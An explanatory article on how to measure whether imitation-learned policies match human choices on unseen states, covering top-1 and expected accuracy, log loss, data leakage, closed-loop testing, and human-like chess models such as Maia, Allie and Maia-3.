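# Measuring how closely a learned policy matches human choices on unseen states

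## What is measured: predictions, scores and unseen states

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers use it to build driving software, robot controllers and game-playing programs, and one stage of chatbot training, fine-tuning on written examples, works the same way. To check the result, they usually keep some of the recorded decisions out of training and measure how well the program predicts them. This check is easy to run because the program doesn't have to control a real car or robot. But people who build these programs mostly want to know whether the program behaves like a person once it acts for itself, or whether it does the task well. A good prediction score guarantees neither, and a program can do one without the other.

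### States, actions and policies

A woman cycles to work with a camera and sensors on her bicycle. Every second, they record the road ahead, her speed, her distance from the kerb, and whether she then pedals, coasts, brakes or turns. Her situation at each second is a state, and what she does in it is an action. Each ride from door to door is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is its horizon, H. A fifteen-minute ride has a horizon of 900.

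A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The probability of action a in state s is π(a | s). The cyclist has a policy too, although nobody could write it down. The demonstrator's policy can be good or bad, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical study of imitation, so a perfect copy of a careless cyclist would also be careless.

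Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to make such a copy. A training algorithm compares the model's action with hers in the state logged at each second, and adjusts the model until its actions fit hers. In the most basic version that Foster and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks, from a set of candidate policies, the one whose actions differ from the demonstrator's least often. The procedure does not measure whether the policy arrives at work. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, describes training a robot arm in the same way: the policy receives the current camera images and joint positions and has to predict the demonstrator's next move. As Cowling notes, a large network can memorise the training examples, so a good fit to them proves little. The policy has to be tested on held-out data, meaning recorded decisions that were not used in training.

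### The scores and their formulas

Suppose the held-out data consist of N states, and that the person took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these states in which the policy's most probable action is the one the person took:

$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s_i) = a_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two actions agree and 0 when they differ. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) uses this as its main score and calls it move-matching accuracy.

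Top-k accuracy is more lenient. It counts a hit whenever the person's action is anywhere among the k actions that the policy ranks highest:

$$\text{top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i \in \text{Top}_k(s_i)\right]$$

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports top-3 accuracy as well as top-1 accuracy because a player often has several plausible moves. Top-3 accuracy is less informative when there are few actions. If the only choices are pedal, coast, brake and turn, even a poor policy will usually have the human's choice in its top three. Ties can also inflate accuracy. A policy that gives every action the same probability ranks them all joint first, so it appears to be always right. Because of this problem, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) also reports how many moves tied with the move the person played.

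Top-1 and top-k accuracy depend only on the order of the policy's probabilities. Expected accuracy depends on their size. It is the average probability that the policy gave to the person's action:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the policy acts by drawing at random from its own probabilities, this is the chance that the draw matches what the person did. Log loss starts from the same probabilities and takes the logarithm before averaging:

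$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Lower scores are better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The score is 0 when the policy gives the person's action a probability of 1, 0.69 nats when the probability is 0.5, 4.6 nats when it is 0.01, and infinite when it is 0.

The angle of a handlebar or a robot joint is a number on a continuous scale, where exact matches hardly ever happen. Researchers then measure action error, the average distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Cowling computes it over several future steps and several joints at once:

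$$\text{action error} = \frac{1}{NTJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left|\hat{a}_{n,t,j} - a_{n,t,j}\right|$$

Here N is the number of camera frames, T is the number of steps the robot would carry out before planning again, J is the number of joints, $a$ is the demonstrator's value, and $\hat{a}$ is the policy's. Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, so two action errors can be compared fairly only when T is the same for both.

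### A fork in the path

Suppose the cycle path now splits in front of a pond, where 60% of cyclists go left (A) and 40% go right (B). Four policies score as follows on their choices.

| Probability the policy gives to A | Top-1 accuracy | Expected accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (always A) | 60% | 0.600 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.598 | 1.848 |
| 0.60 (the true split) | 60% | 0.520 | 0.673 |
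| 0.51 | 60% | 0.502 | 0.689 |

The policy that always predicts A is right for about 60 cyclists in 100, so its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. The policy with the true 60/40 split also has A as its most probable action, so its top-1 accuracy is the same 60%. Its expected accuracy is lower, at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, even though its probabilities are exactly right. Log loss ranks the true split higher, because its log loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats, while that of "always A" is infinite because it gives zero probability to the choice that 40 cyclists in 100 make.

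If q is the probability that the policy gives to A, expected accuracy is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which rises in a straight line and is highest at q = 1. Log loss, −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.6. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) works through the same numbers for an experiment in which six people out of ten defect and four cooperate. Its error rate, which is one minus expected accuracy, is 0.40 for predicting certain defection and 0.48 for predicting the exact split. On any data, the error rate is lowest for a prediction that gives probability 1 to the most common action.

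*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can never expect to gain by announcing probabilities other than the ones she believes, and as strictly proper if any other announcement makes her expected score worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, and it averages 0.48 for the true split and 0.80 for "always A". Expected accuracy is not proper, because a forecaster who believes in 60/40 does better by announcing 100/0. Top-1 accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest forecast gets the highest expected score, but so does every other forecast that puts A above one half.

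*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) criticizes accuracy as "not a proper scoring rule". The criticism is sound, but the wording is slightly too strong, because accuracy is proper, though not strictly proper, by Gneiting and Raftery's definition. The guide gives the example of a mailbox in which 80% of messages are spam. One filter gives every message an 80% chance of being spam, while another gives 95% to the obvious cases and 30% to the likely innocent ones. Both can reach 80% accuracy, but only the second is useful for sorting mail.

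A policy that sends every cyclist left and a policy that reproduces the crowd's choices can therefore both have a top-1 accuracy of 60%, and the policy that sends everyone left has the higher expected accuracy. How much this matters depends on what the policy is for. If it only has to get one bicycle to the office, always going left is fine. But a town planner who uses it to simulate a thousand cyclists and decide how wide to build each path would wrongly conclude that nobody uses the right-hand path.

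Top-1 accuracy and expected accuracy sometimes rank models differently in practice. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested a chess model before and after an extra round of training on clock times and game outcomes. On one benchmark of rapid games, top-1 accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.9% while expected accuracy rose from 0.418 to 0.443. Siu and Istead read gains of this kind as a sign of better calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities are closer to the real frequencies. They may be right, but a model can also raise its expected accuracy by making its probabilities more extreme than they should be. Measuring log loss on the same positions would help distinguish between these explanations.

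Log loss has its own faults. It becomes infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to an action that someone takes. D'Eon and colleagues give the case of three possible actions, the first of which one person in a hundred picks. A forecast of 0, 20% and 80% is then nearly perfect, but it gets the same infinite loss as a badly wrong forecast that puts everything on the second action. Log loss is also hard to interpret on its own, because its best value is not zero. At the fork, no forecast can get below 0.673 nats, because the variation in people's choices sets a predictability ceiling. Worse, if the next crowd split 90/10, the 60/40 policy's log loss would fall to 0.551 even though the policy would now fit the crowd badly. For these reasons d'Eon and colleagues recommend the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies, which is zero for a perfect match. They recommend it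 for simple, interpretable models and for experiments in which many people face the same situation. For large neural networks they consider a proper score sufficient, and a cyclist hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so log loss remains the sensible choice for most cloned policies.

The choice of formula also matters for continuous actions. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists the median as the best forecast under absolute error and the mean as the best under squared error. Suppose going left at the fork means turning the handlebar to −30° and going right means turning it to +30°. The cyclists' median angle is −30°, which follows the left path, but their mean angle is −6°, which leads into the pond. A policy that steers into the pond has an average squared error of 864, which is better than the 1,440 for a policy that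 always goes left. Average absolute error ranks the two policies correctly, with 28.8 for the pond and 24 for the left path.

### Actions that people seldom take

Averages over all states can also hide errors in rare but important states. Suppose the cyclist brakes in one second out of twenty and pedals in the rest. A policy that always pedals has a top-1 accuracy of 95% and an expected accuracy of 0.95, but all its errors occur in the 5% of states where the cyclist brakes, such as at a red light, and where an error is dangerous.

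Log loss exposes the policy that gives braking zero probability, but a superficial change can hide the problem again. If the policy instead gives braking a probability of 5% in every state, its log loss is only 0.199 nats and its top-1 accuracy is still 95%. A policy that gives braking a probability of 90% when the cyclist brakes and 1% when she does not would score 0.015 nats. A reader who sees only the 0.199 cannot tell that the first policy brakes at random, regardless of traffic.

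The remedy is to score the rare action separately. Recall is the share of the driver's braking moments at which the policy also brakes. Precision is the share of the policy's braking moments at which the driver also braked. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Another option is to compute accuracy for each action and average the results with equal weight, which gives the never-braking policy 50% instead of 95%. The scikit-learn documentation warns that equal weights can exaggerate the importance of rare, unimportant actions, so the evaluator still has to decide which actions matter.

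In Dziwniel and Lu's chess test data, players resigned in 7,476 of about 1.5 million positions, or 0.5%, so a model that never predicted resignation would be right 99.5% of the time. They report precision and recall rather than accuracy. Their model with access to the players' clocks had a precision of 0.292 and a recall of 0.449, so about seven in ten of its predicted resignations were wrong and it missed more than half of the real ones. Without the clocks, the same model had a slightly higher recall (0.497) but a lower precision (0.195).

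Separate scores are less certain than an overall score. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports the accuracy of a model called Allie by kind of move. Its accuracy is 55.7% ± 0.1 points over all moves and 70.4% ± 4.1 points for en passant, an unusual pawn capture. The margin for en passant is wider because the test games contain so few of these captures.

### Keeping the test data apart

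All these scores require held-out states that are new to the policy. Shuffling all the logged seconds and setting some aside does not ensure this. At second 412 of a ride, the cyclist is in almost the same place, at almost the same speed, as at seconds 411 and 413. If those two seconds are in the training data, a policy can correctly predict the cyclist's choice at second 412 through memorization, a problem researchers call leakage.

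The mistake is common. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer described pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random, and four others gave similar causes for leaks they had seen. *FLINT* (2026), which presents a system that judges whether a vehicle can cross rough ground, avoided the mistake by assigning each whole drive to either training or validation.

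*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) shows how much the choice of split can affect a score. Its experiment trained the same type of network under three splits and measured image quality in decibels, where higher is better. The network scored 17.65 on randomly chosen frames, 17.28 on frames from a later part of the training scenes, and 16.16 on scenes absent from training. Splitting by time therefore removed only about a quarter of the gap between random frames and new scenes. The task was to separate the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them, which involves no decisions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to policies. The cause still applies, because the street and weather stay the same throughout a ride.

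What a held-out score means therefore depends on the unit that the researchers held out:

- A split by state asks whether the policy can fill gaps in rides it has mostly seen.
- A split by whole episode asks about a new ride, usually by the same cyclist on the same streets.
- A split by person asks about a cyclist who contributed nothing to the training data.
- A split by environment asks about a different town.

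Researchers can easily claim more than their split between training and test data supports. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of recorded runs by software agents, puts each run entirely in training or test, but every task template and almost every simulated world appears in both. According to its documentation, the test measures generalisation to new runs, but not to new tasks or worlds. Dziwniel and Lu test on chess games from May 2026, later than anything in their training data. Splitting by date prevents the same game from appearing in both sets, but the same player can appear in both. Siu and Istead add a test on tournament games from a different archive, which comes closer to testing a change of environment.

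The similarity between neighbouring states also affects how far one can trust the score. Nine hundred seconds from one ride amount to far fewer than 900 independent tests. Cowling scores up to 13,372 held-out frames, but they come from only 25 demonstrations, and Cowling bases the error margins on the variation between demonstrations. Dziwniel and Lu likewise use the game as the unit of analysis when they compare their system with a rival.

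Finally, a score needs a baseline, the result of some trivially simple policy on the same data. "Always pedal" is one, at 95%. A better one for anything that unfolds in time is "do whatever she did a second ago". If her braking comes in bursts of five seconds, one burst in every hundred seconds, this rule is wrong only when a burst starts and when it ends, and it scores 98%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a standard way to take the baseline into account, the skill score:

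$$\text{skill} = \frac{S_{\text{policy}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A policy with 98.5% accuracy has a skill of only 0.25 when measured against the 98% baseline and an ideal of 100%. Gneiting and Raftery also caution that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. For example, a policy tested on an empty canal path can score higher than a better policy tested in rush hour.

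### Two meanings of "unseen"

Even a strict split leaves out policy-induced states, which the policy reaches through its own actions. The held-out rides contain only recorded states. The policy never trained on them, but the cyclist steered herself into each one. If the policy steers a little too far to the right, a second later it may be twenty centimetres from the kerb, where she never rides, and the recordings hold no example of how to get back. This makes another mistake more likely, a process known as compounding error. Holding out more rides, riders or towns does not add policy-induced states, because nobody in the recordings made the policy's mistakes.

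Open-loop evaluation means scoring predictions on recorded states, with no effect of the policy's actions on what comes next. After each answer the recording simply moves on to what the person did, and the policy starts afresh from there. Closed-loop evaluation means letting the policy act and scoring what happens, and one such run is a rollout. In the notation of Foster and colleagues, with the demonstrator's policy written π*, the open-loop error rate for predictable demonstrators is

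$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr_{s_h \sim \pi^*}\left[\pi(s_h) \neq \pi^*(s_h)\right]$$

The small print under "Pr" carries the whole difference: the states come from π*. In a rollout they come from π.

The rule "repeat what the demonstrator did a second ago" shows how much open-loop scores and closed-loop behaviour can differ. The rule scores 98% in open loop. In closed loop, the policy can only copy its own last action, so once it is pedalling a bicycle, it never stops. Cloned policies can end up behaving similarly. Cowling cites earlier work in which policies with access to recent history learned to repeat the demonstrator's previous action instead of predicting the next one.

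Rollouts also require separate measurements of likeness and success. One can measure success by recording whether the bicycle reaches the office without hitting anything, and likeness by comparing its rides with hers, for example in how often it brakes and how much room it leaves when it passes a parked car. Dziwniel and Lu call their model's play more human-like based only on open-loop scores, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it in games against people.

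Closed-loop results are closer to what users of a policy care about, but they also have gaps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of driving software, sets out what each method can establish. Replaying recorded drives is a quick way to measure, on real data, how closely the software matches the human driver. It cannot establish whether the software recovers from its own errors, and it often penalises a different manoeuvre that was just as safe. Simulated rollouts do test recovery and the reactions of other road users. But most rollouts of driving software take place in a simulator, so the states the policy reaches depend partly on how the simulator's designers thought other drivers behave. The survey notes that such tests alone cannot establish validity on real roads.

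## Chess: predicting the move a person will play

Online chess provides nearly everything a held-out test needs. Lichess, a free website where people had played over a billion games by 2020, publishes its games with every move, both players' ratings and the time left on their clocks. The position is the state and the move is the action. A player's rating rises when she wins and falls when she loses, and a player rated 200 points above her opponent wins about three games in four. In 2020 the average rating on Lichess was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000.

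In chess, too, playing like a person is clearly different from playing well. Programs have beaten the best humans for about twenty years, but a program that always finds the best move is a poor imitation of a club player.

### How move matching became the standard score

Chess websites have long offered weakened programs as opponents, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the programs search. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether such a program plays like a weaker person. They built nine test sets, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. For every position, they checked whether the program's move matched the player's.

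Fifteen versions of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Limiting the search did not make Stockfish's moves more like those of weak players. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and one of the strongest versions predicted even fairly weak players best. Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of moves, but its accuracy hardly varied with the player's rating. One version matched 40% of moves whether the player was rated 1100 or 1900. A program can therefore win as often as a 1300-rated player while making quite different moves, and a score based on wins and losses would not show the difference.

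McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained Leela's type of network on human games instead of Leela's own. The result, Maia, was a set of nine models, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Their accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 model predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to 52.9%, when it predicted those of 1900-rated players. Each model was most accurate near its training band, usually one band higher, though the peaks were shallow. Any two of the five models the study compared chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, so much of what a model learned applied to players of every level.

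### From nine models to one

Nine separate models can give erratic predictions. The 1300 model may predict the right move, the 1400 model a blunder, and the 1500 model the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine with a single network that receives both players' ratings as input. The paper also added a test of coherence, in which a model's predictions for a position are monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises with every step up in rating. Maia's predictions were monotonic for about 1% of positions and Maia-2's for about 27%.

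Coherence is a useful addition to top-1 accuracy, which is computed one rating band at a time and so cannot detect such jumps. But the test compares the model's predictions with each other, not with the moves people play, so a model could pass with probabilities that rise smoothly but are all wrong. Nobody knows in what share of positions real players improve from each rating band to the next.

Tang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 53.25% for Maia-2 across three groups of players, against 51.39% for the best single Maia model. But Maia was meant to be used with a different model for each skill level. Picking the best of the three Maia models they tested for each group raises Maia's average to 52.43%, which reduces Maia-2's lead from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points.

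Allie, the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, predicts each move from all the earlier moves in the game, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. It also predicts how long the player will think and whether they will resign. One version uses these predictions to guide a search through possible continuations, and it searches longer where it predicts a person would think longer.

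Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, returned to a picture of the board. Their network, Maia-3, processes the 64 squares as separate units and learns which squares matter to each other, for example because a rook could move between them. They tested it on the 884,049 positions that Allie's developers had collected, which makes the models directly comparable:

| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Searches ahead | Top-1 accuracy |
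|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (model nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in total | no | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | yes | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | no | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, predicted people's moves better than Maia or Maia-2, even though, as far as Allie's developers know, nobody trained it specifically to play chess. The small version of Maia-3 predicted moves almost as well as Allie with a seventieth of the parameters, so the way a model represents the board matters a good deal.

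### What the test set leaves out

The 57.1% figure comes only from positions in blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for all her moves. The test set omits the opening of each game and the moves that players made when short of time.

The opening cut almost certainly removes the first ten plies of each game, where a ply is one move by one player, but papers describe it differently. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, whose authors built the test set, gives the cut as the first 5 moves and cites the 2020 Maia study, which gives it as 10 plies. These descriptions agree, since five moves by each side make ten plies. Dziwniel and Lu also use ten plies when they follow Maia-3's protocol. Monroe and colleagues, however, write that the cut removes the first 10 moves, which Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, takes to mean twenty plies.

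The first cut removes opening moves, because players and models can both memorise them. The second removes moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected these to be close to random.

Dziwniel and Lu measured what these choices do to the number. They ran the released Maia-3 on games from May 2026 and lifted the restrictions one after another:

| Positions tested | Number | Maia-3's top-1 accuracy |
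|---|---|---|
| Blitz, with both cuts | 515,927 | 57.46% |
| All blitz positions | 721,907 | 57.04% |
| Blitz, rapid and bullet, no cuts | 1,485,359 | 55.45% |

The cuts remove more than a quarter of all blitz positions but raise the score by only 0.4 points. Based on the table, Maia-3 matched about 56.0% of the moves in the removed positions. The other time controls make more difference. Players have more time in rapid games than in blitz, and only about a minute each in bullet. Maia-3 matched about 53.9% of the moves in rapid and bullet games, probably in part because it had learned only from blitz.

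### Which moves are easier to predict

Maia models predict human moves more accurately when given the earlier moves, although in theory the best move depends only on the current position and a few details such as the right to castle. In the 2020 study, showing Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 points. Monroe and colleagues found that the small Maia-3 scored 54.0% without history and 55.4% with the seven preceding positions, and that extending the history to 31 positions gave no further improvement. These results contradict Tang and colleagues, who left history out of Maia-2 because they considered its effect on people "anecdotally small".

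Move history improved predictions most for low-rated players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves contain information about the player. For example, a player who has just brought two pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack even if it is unsound. In a recorded game, people made all the moves in the history, but when the model plays, half of them are its own, so a test on recorded positions cannot show whether the improvement would persist.

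Accuracy also depends on the player's rating. Monroe and colleagues found that it levels off at around 50% for weak and average players, and that bigger networks barely improve it. They believe these players choose moves for simple reasons but inconsistently, so a better model has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves rest on calculation that is hard for a network to reproduce. Maia-3's advantage over Allie without search reached 5 points among very strong players.

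This may explain why searching ahead had opposite effects in different studies. It lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points on players rated 1100 to 1900, while it helped Allie only with players rated 2300 or more. Carlson's system, Matilda, takes the sixteen moves with the highest probability under Maia-3, has Stockfish evaluate them, and adjusts their probabilities. On blitz games by players above 3000, this raised top-1 accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was largest where Maia-3's most probable move lost material to a tactic and the human had seen the danger.

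Carlson also found that engine accounts and accounts Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw positions above 3000. A researcher who did not remove these accounts would mostly be measuring how well a model predicts other programs.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that all the models predicted moves more accurately when the player's move was close to the best one, and when the position offered only one good move. Maia still correctly predicted blunders more often than Leela did. This is better evidence that Maia plays like a human than its overall score, because a model that only predicts good moves would fail on every blunder.

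Access to the clock also helps a model predict moves, especially when players are short of time. In Dziwniel and Lu's comparison of models with and without the clock, access added only 0.73 points of accuracy overall, but 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The model with the clock matched 59.1% of moves in that low-time group, compared with 54.8% when players had more than half their time left. Hurried moves are therefore far from random, although part of the difference may arise because they tend to come late in the game, when human moves are easier to predict.

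### How certain the scores are

Monroe and colleagues give their result as 57.1% ± 0.1 points. This is the margin one gets by treating all 884,049 positions as independent:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.571 \times 0.429}{884{,}049}} \approx 0.001$$

But the positions come from about 18,000 games, or 49 positions per game, and positions from the same game are not independent tests. A model that predicts the wrong plan for a player may miss several moves in a row. If each game contributes m positions and the correlation between hits within a game is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.02 would nearly double the variance here and widen the margin from 0.10 to 0.14 points.

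To correct for this, the analyst clusters by game, repeatedly drawing whole games at random, recomputing the score each time, and reporting how much it varies. Dziwniel and Lu did this when they compared their large model with Maia-3, and found a lead of 1.34 points with an interval from 1.29 to 1.39. The 1.2-point gap between Maia-3 and Allie with search would still be clearly above zero after this correction. The 0.2-point gain from adding search to Allie is less certain, although testing both versions on the same positions removes some of the noise.

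A few prolific players can dominate a test set in the same way. Carlson's test above 3000 had 36,650 positions from only 105 people, and ten of them supplied 39%. Carlson therefore resampled players instead of games. The estimated improvement in log loss was 22%, with an interval of 18% to 26%, which is wide for so many positions.

### The likeliest move and the sampled move

Top-1 accuracy describes a program that always plays its most probable move. A program meant to play like a person usually samples, drawing each move at random according to its probabilities, so expected accuracy describes it better.

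Siu and Istead report both scores for several models. Their own model, UniMaia, keeps a strong Leela network unchanged and adds a second network that reads a description in ordinary language, such as the players' strength or the opening they chose. A version called UniMaia-Aux is also trained on clock times and game outcomes.

| Model | Blitz: top-1 | Blitz: expected | Rapid: top-1 | Rapid: expected |
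|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela network | 41.3% | 0.306 | 40.8% | 0.304 |
| Maia | 50.4% | 0.382 | 50.9% | 0.383 |
| Maia-2 | 52.3% | 0.410 | 52.8% | 0.414 |
| Allie | 56.4% | 0.441 | 56.0% | 0.435 |
| UniMaia | 55.5% | 0.422 | 55.4% | 0.418 |
| UniMaia-Aux | 54.7% | 0.438 | 54.9% | 0.443 |

On rapid games, UniMaia-Aux ranks third in top-1 accuracy but first in expected accuracy, so which model is the most human-like depends on the metric, even for the same positions. On blitz games, Allie ranks first on both.

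Expected accuracy is 10 to 14 percentage points lower than top-1 accuracy for every model. Allie matches the human move 44% of the time when it samples its moves and 56% when it always plays the likeliest one. This gap is not a defect, because a model whose probabilities were exactly right for players of a given rating would also have one. Its expected accuracy would equal the rate at which two such players choose the same move in the same position, and always playing the likeliest move would match them more often than that.

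### Forty moves in a row

A game of average length has roughly 40 moves by each player. If a model matches each move with a probability of 57.1%, and the matches are independent, the chance of matching all 40 is

$$0.571^{40} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 2 in 10 billion. This looks like a devastating result for a model that is supposed to imitate people.

The figure of 2 in 10 billion is not a reliable forecast, partly because the independence assumption behind it is wrong. If the model matched 67.1% of the moves in half of all games and 47.1% in the other half, the average would still be 57.1%, but the chance of matching every move in a game would rise to about 6 in 100 million, roughly 300 times higher.

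More importantly, a person would fail the same test. If two players of equal strength choose the same move half the time, the chance that one of them reproduces 40 moves by the other is about 1 in a trillion, which is lower than the model's. A player can play like a human by making choices that people make, without matching a particular person's choice every time several moves are reasonable.

A model with a 57.1% chance of matching each human move will match 1.3 moves on average before it first departs from the recorded game (0.571 / 0.429). After that, the record contains no human move for the position on the board, so an open-loop test covers almost nothing that happens when the model plays a full game.

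### What happens in whole games

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports the largest test of whole games. Maia and four versions of Allie played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The aim was for each program to be as strong as its opponent. The paper calculates a performance rating from the results, which is the rating a player would need to achieve the same score against the same opponents, and compares it with the opponents' average rating.

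| Program | Top-1 accuracy on recorded positions | Average gap to opponents' rating | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest rating) | 51.6% | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 55.7% | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move, set to 2500 | not reported | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 55.9% | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
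| Allie, more search where people think longer | 55.9% | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Top-1 accuracy was a poor guide to these results. Allie with sampled moves predicted people's moves 4 percentage points more accurately than Maia did, but the two performed almost identically against 2500-rated players. The two versions with search had the same accuracy, 55.9%, but their performance against those players differed by 210 rating points. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight rating bands, each combination would have about 190 games, which gives a margin of error of roughly 50 rating points either way.

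One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy averages over moves, while a single blunder can decide a game. If a strong player almost never gives away a piece and a model does so in one move out of a hundred, the model's accuracy drops by at most one percentage point. Over 40 moves, however, the model gives away at least one piece in 33% of its games (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A model that gives bad moves a small probability will sometimes play them when it samples, and search removes many of these blunders. Players' comments fit this explanation. For example, a player rated 2038 wrote that Allie's loss of a piece "seemed to come out of nowhere".

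Players also complained repeatedly about Allie's blunders late in the game. On recorded positions, however, Allie predicts human moves more accurately as the game goes on. Late positions may offer few sensible moves, which would keep average accuracy high while making the rare mistakes stand out. Or Allie's own play may lead to endings unlike those in its training data. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. Allie was also tested on unfamiliar positions from games of random moves. Its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, but the test did not measure whether a person would play it.

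After the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie had played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their answers, and Allie's developers call for a test in which players do not know. Tang and colleagues measured likeness less directly, by randomly assigning Lichess players to Maia or Maia-2 and counting rematch requests. Players requested a rematch after 41.2% of games against Maia-2 and 40.3% of games against Maia. People may want a rematch for many reasons, so the request rate is a better measure of how much they enjoyed the game than of how humanlike the program's play was.

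Dziwniel and Lu compared the quality of the moves instead. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the best one, according to Stockfish. On 329,000 recorded positions, people lost 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. In the most hurried positions, moves sampled from the model with access to the clock were within 1.4 centipawns of the human figure. The model without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns less than people did there, so it played too well to match them.

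They then fed the first model false clock readings. In positions where the player had been short of time, people blundered in 11.6% of cases and the model in 11.4%. When the researchers told the model that there was plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. The overall difference of 0.73 points in top-1 accuracy barely reflects this effect. The model chose only one move in each position, and the position always came from a human game. Similar blunder rates in this test therefore show only that the model's first move away from the recorded game is about as good as a human's. The model may still make different mistakes from people, and a whole game it played might not look human.

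### Playing better than the people imitated

A model that always plays the most likely move can be stronger than the players it learned from. Suppose that in some position 45% of players find the right move and the others make one of five different mistakes, 11% each. A model that samples from these probabilities errs 55% of the time, as people do. One that plays the most likely move is always right in this position, as a vote among the players would be, because no single mistake is as common as the right move.

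Programmers control this with a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its original probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the right move from 45% to 77%. As *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* recounts, Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model trained on human games played better than the people in those games when the temperature was low.

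Playing the likeliest move, like taking a vote, only helps where the most popular move is right. If most players make the same mistake, the likeliest move is that mistake. The online games show such a limit. Allie performed at only 2260 when it played the likeliest move and was set to imitate 2500-rated players. These games do not show how much stronger likeliest-move play is than sampling, because the sampled version imitated the opponent's rating instead of 2500.

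Both ways of playing use the same probabilities, so the underlying model has one held-out top-1 score for both. Lowering the temperature suits someone who wants a strong opponent, while sampling suits someone who wants an opponent with human weaknesses. The quality of the sampled moves is worth checking, as Dziwniel and Lu did.

### Predicting one particular player

Maia-3 imitates a typical player of a given rating, but players with the same rating differ. Carlson summarises several attempts to model individual players. In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained Maia further on the games of single players, which raised accuracy on those players by 4 to 5 points but needed at least 5,000 games from each. With around 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better than the individually trained version. A later method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games because it starts from players who resemble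 the new one.

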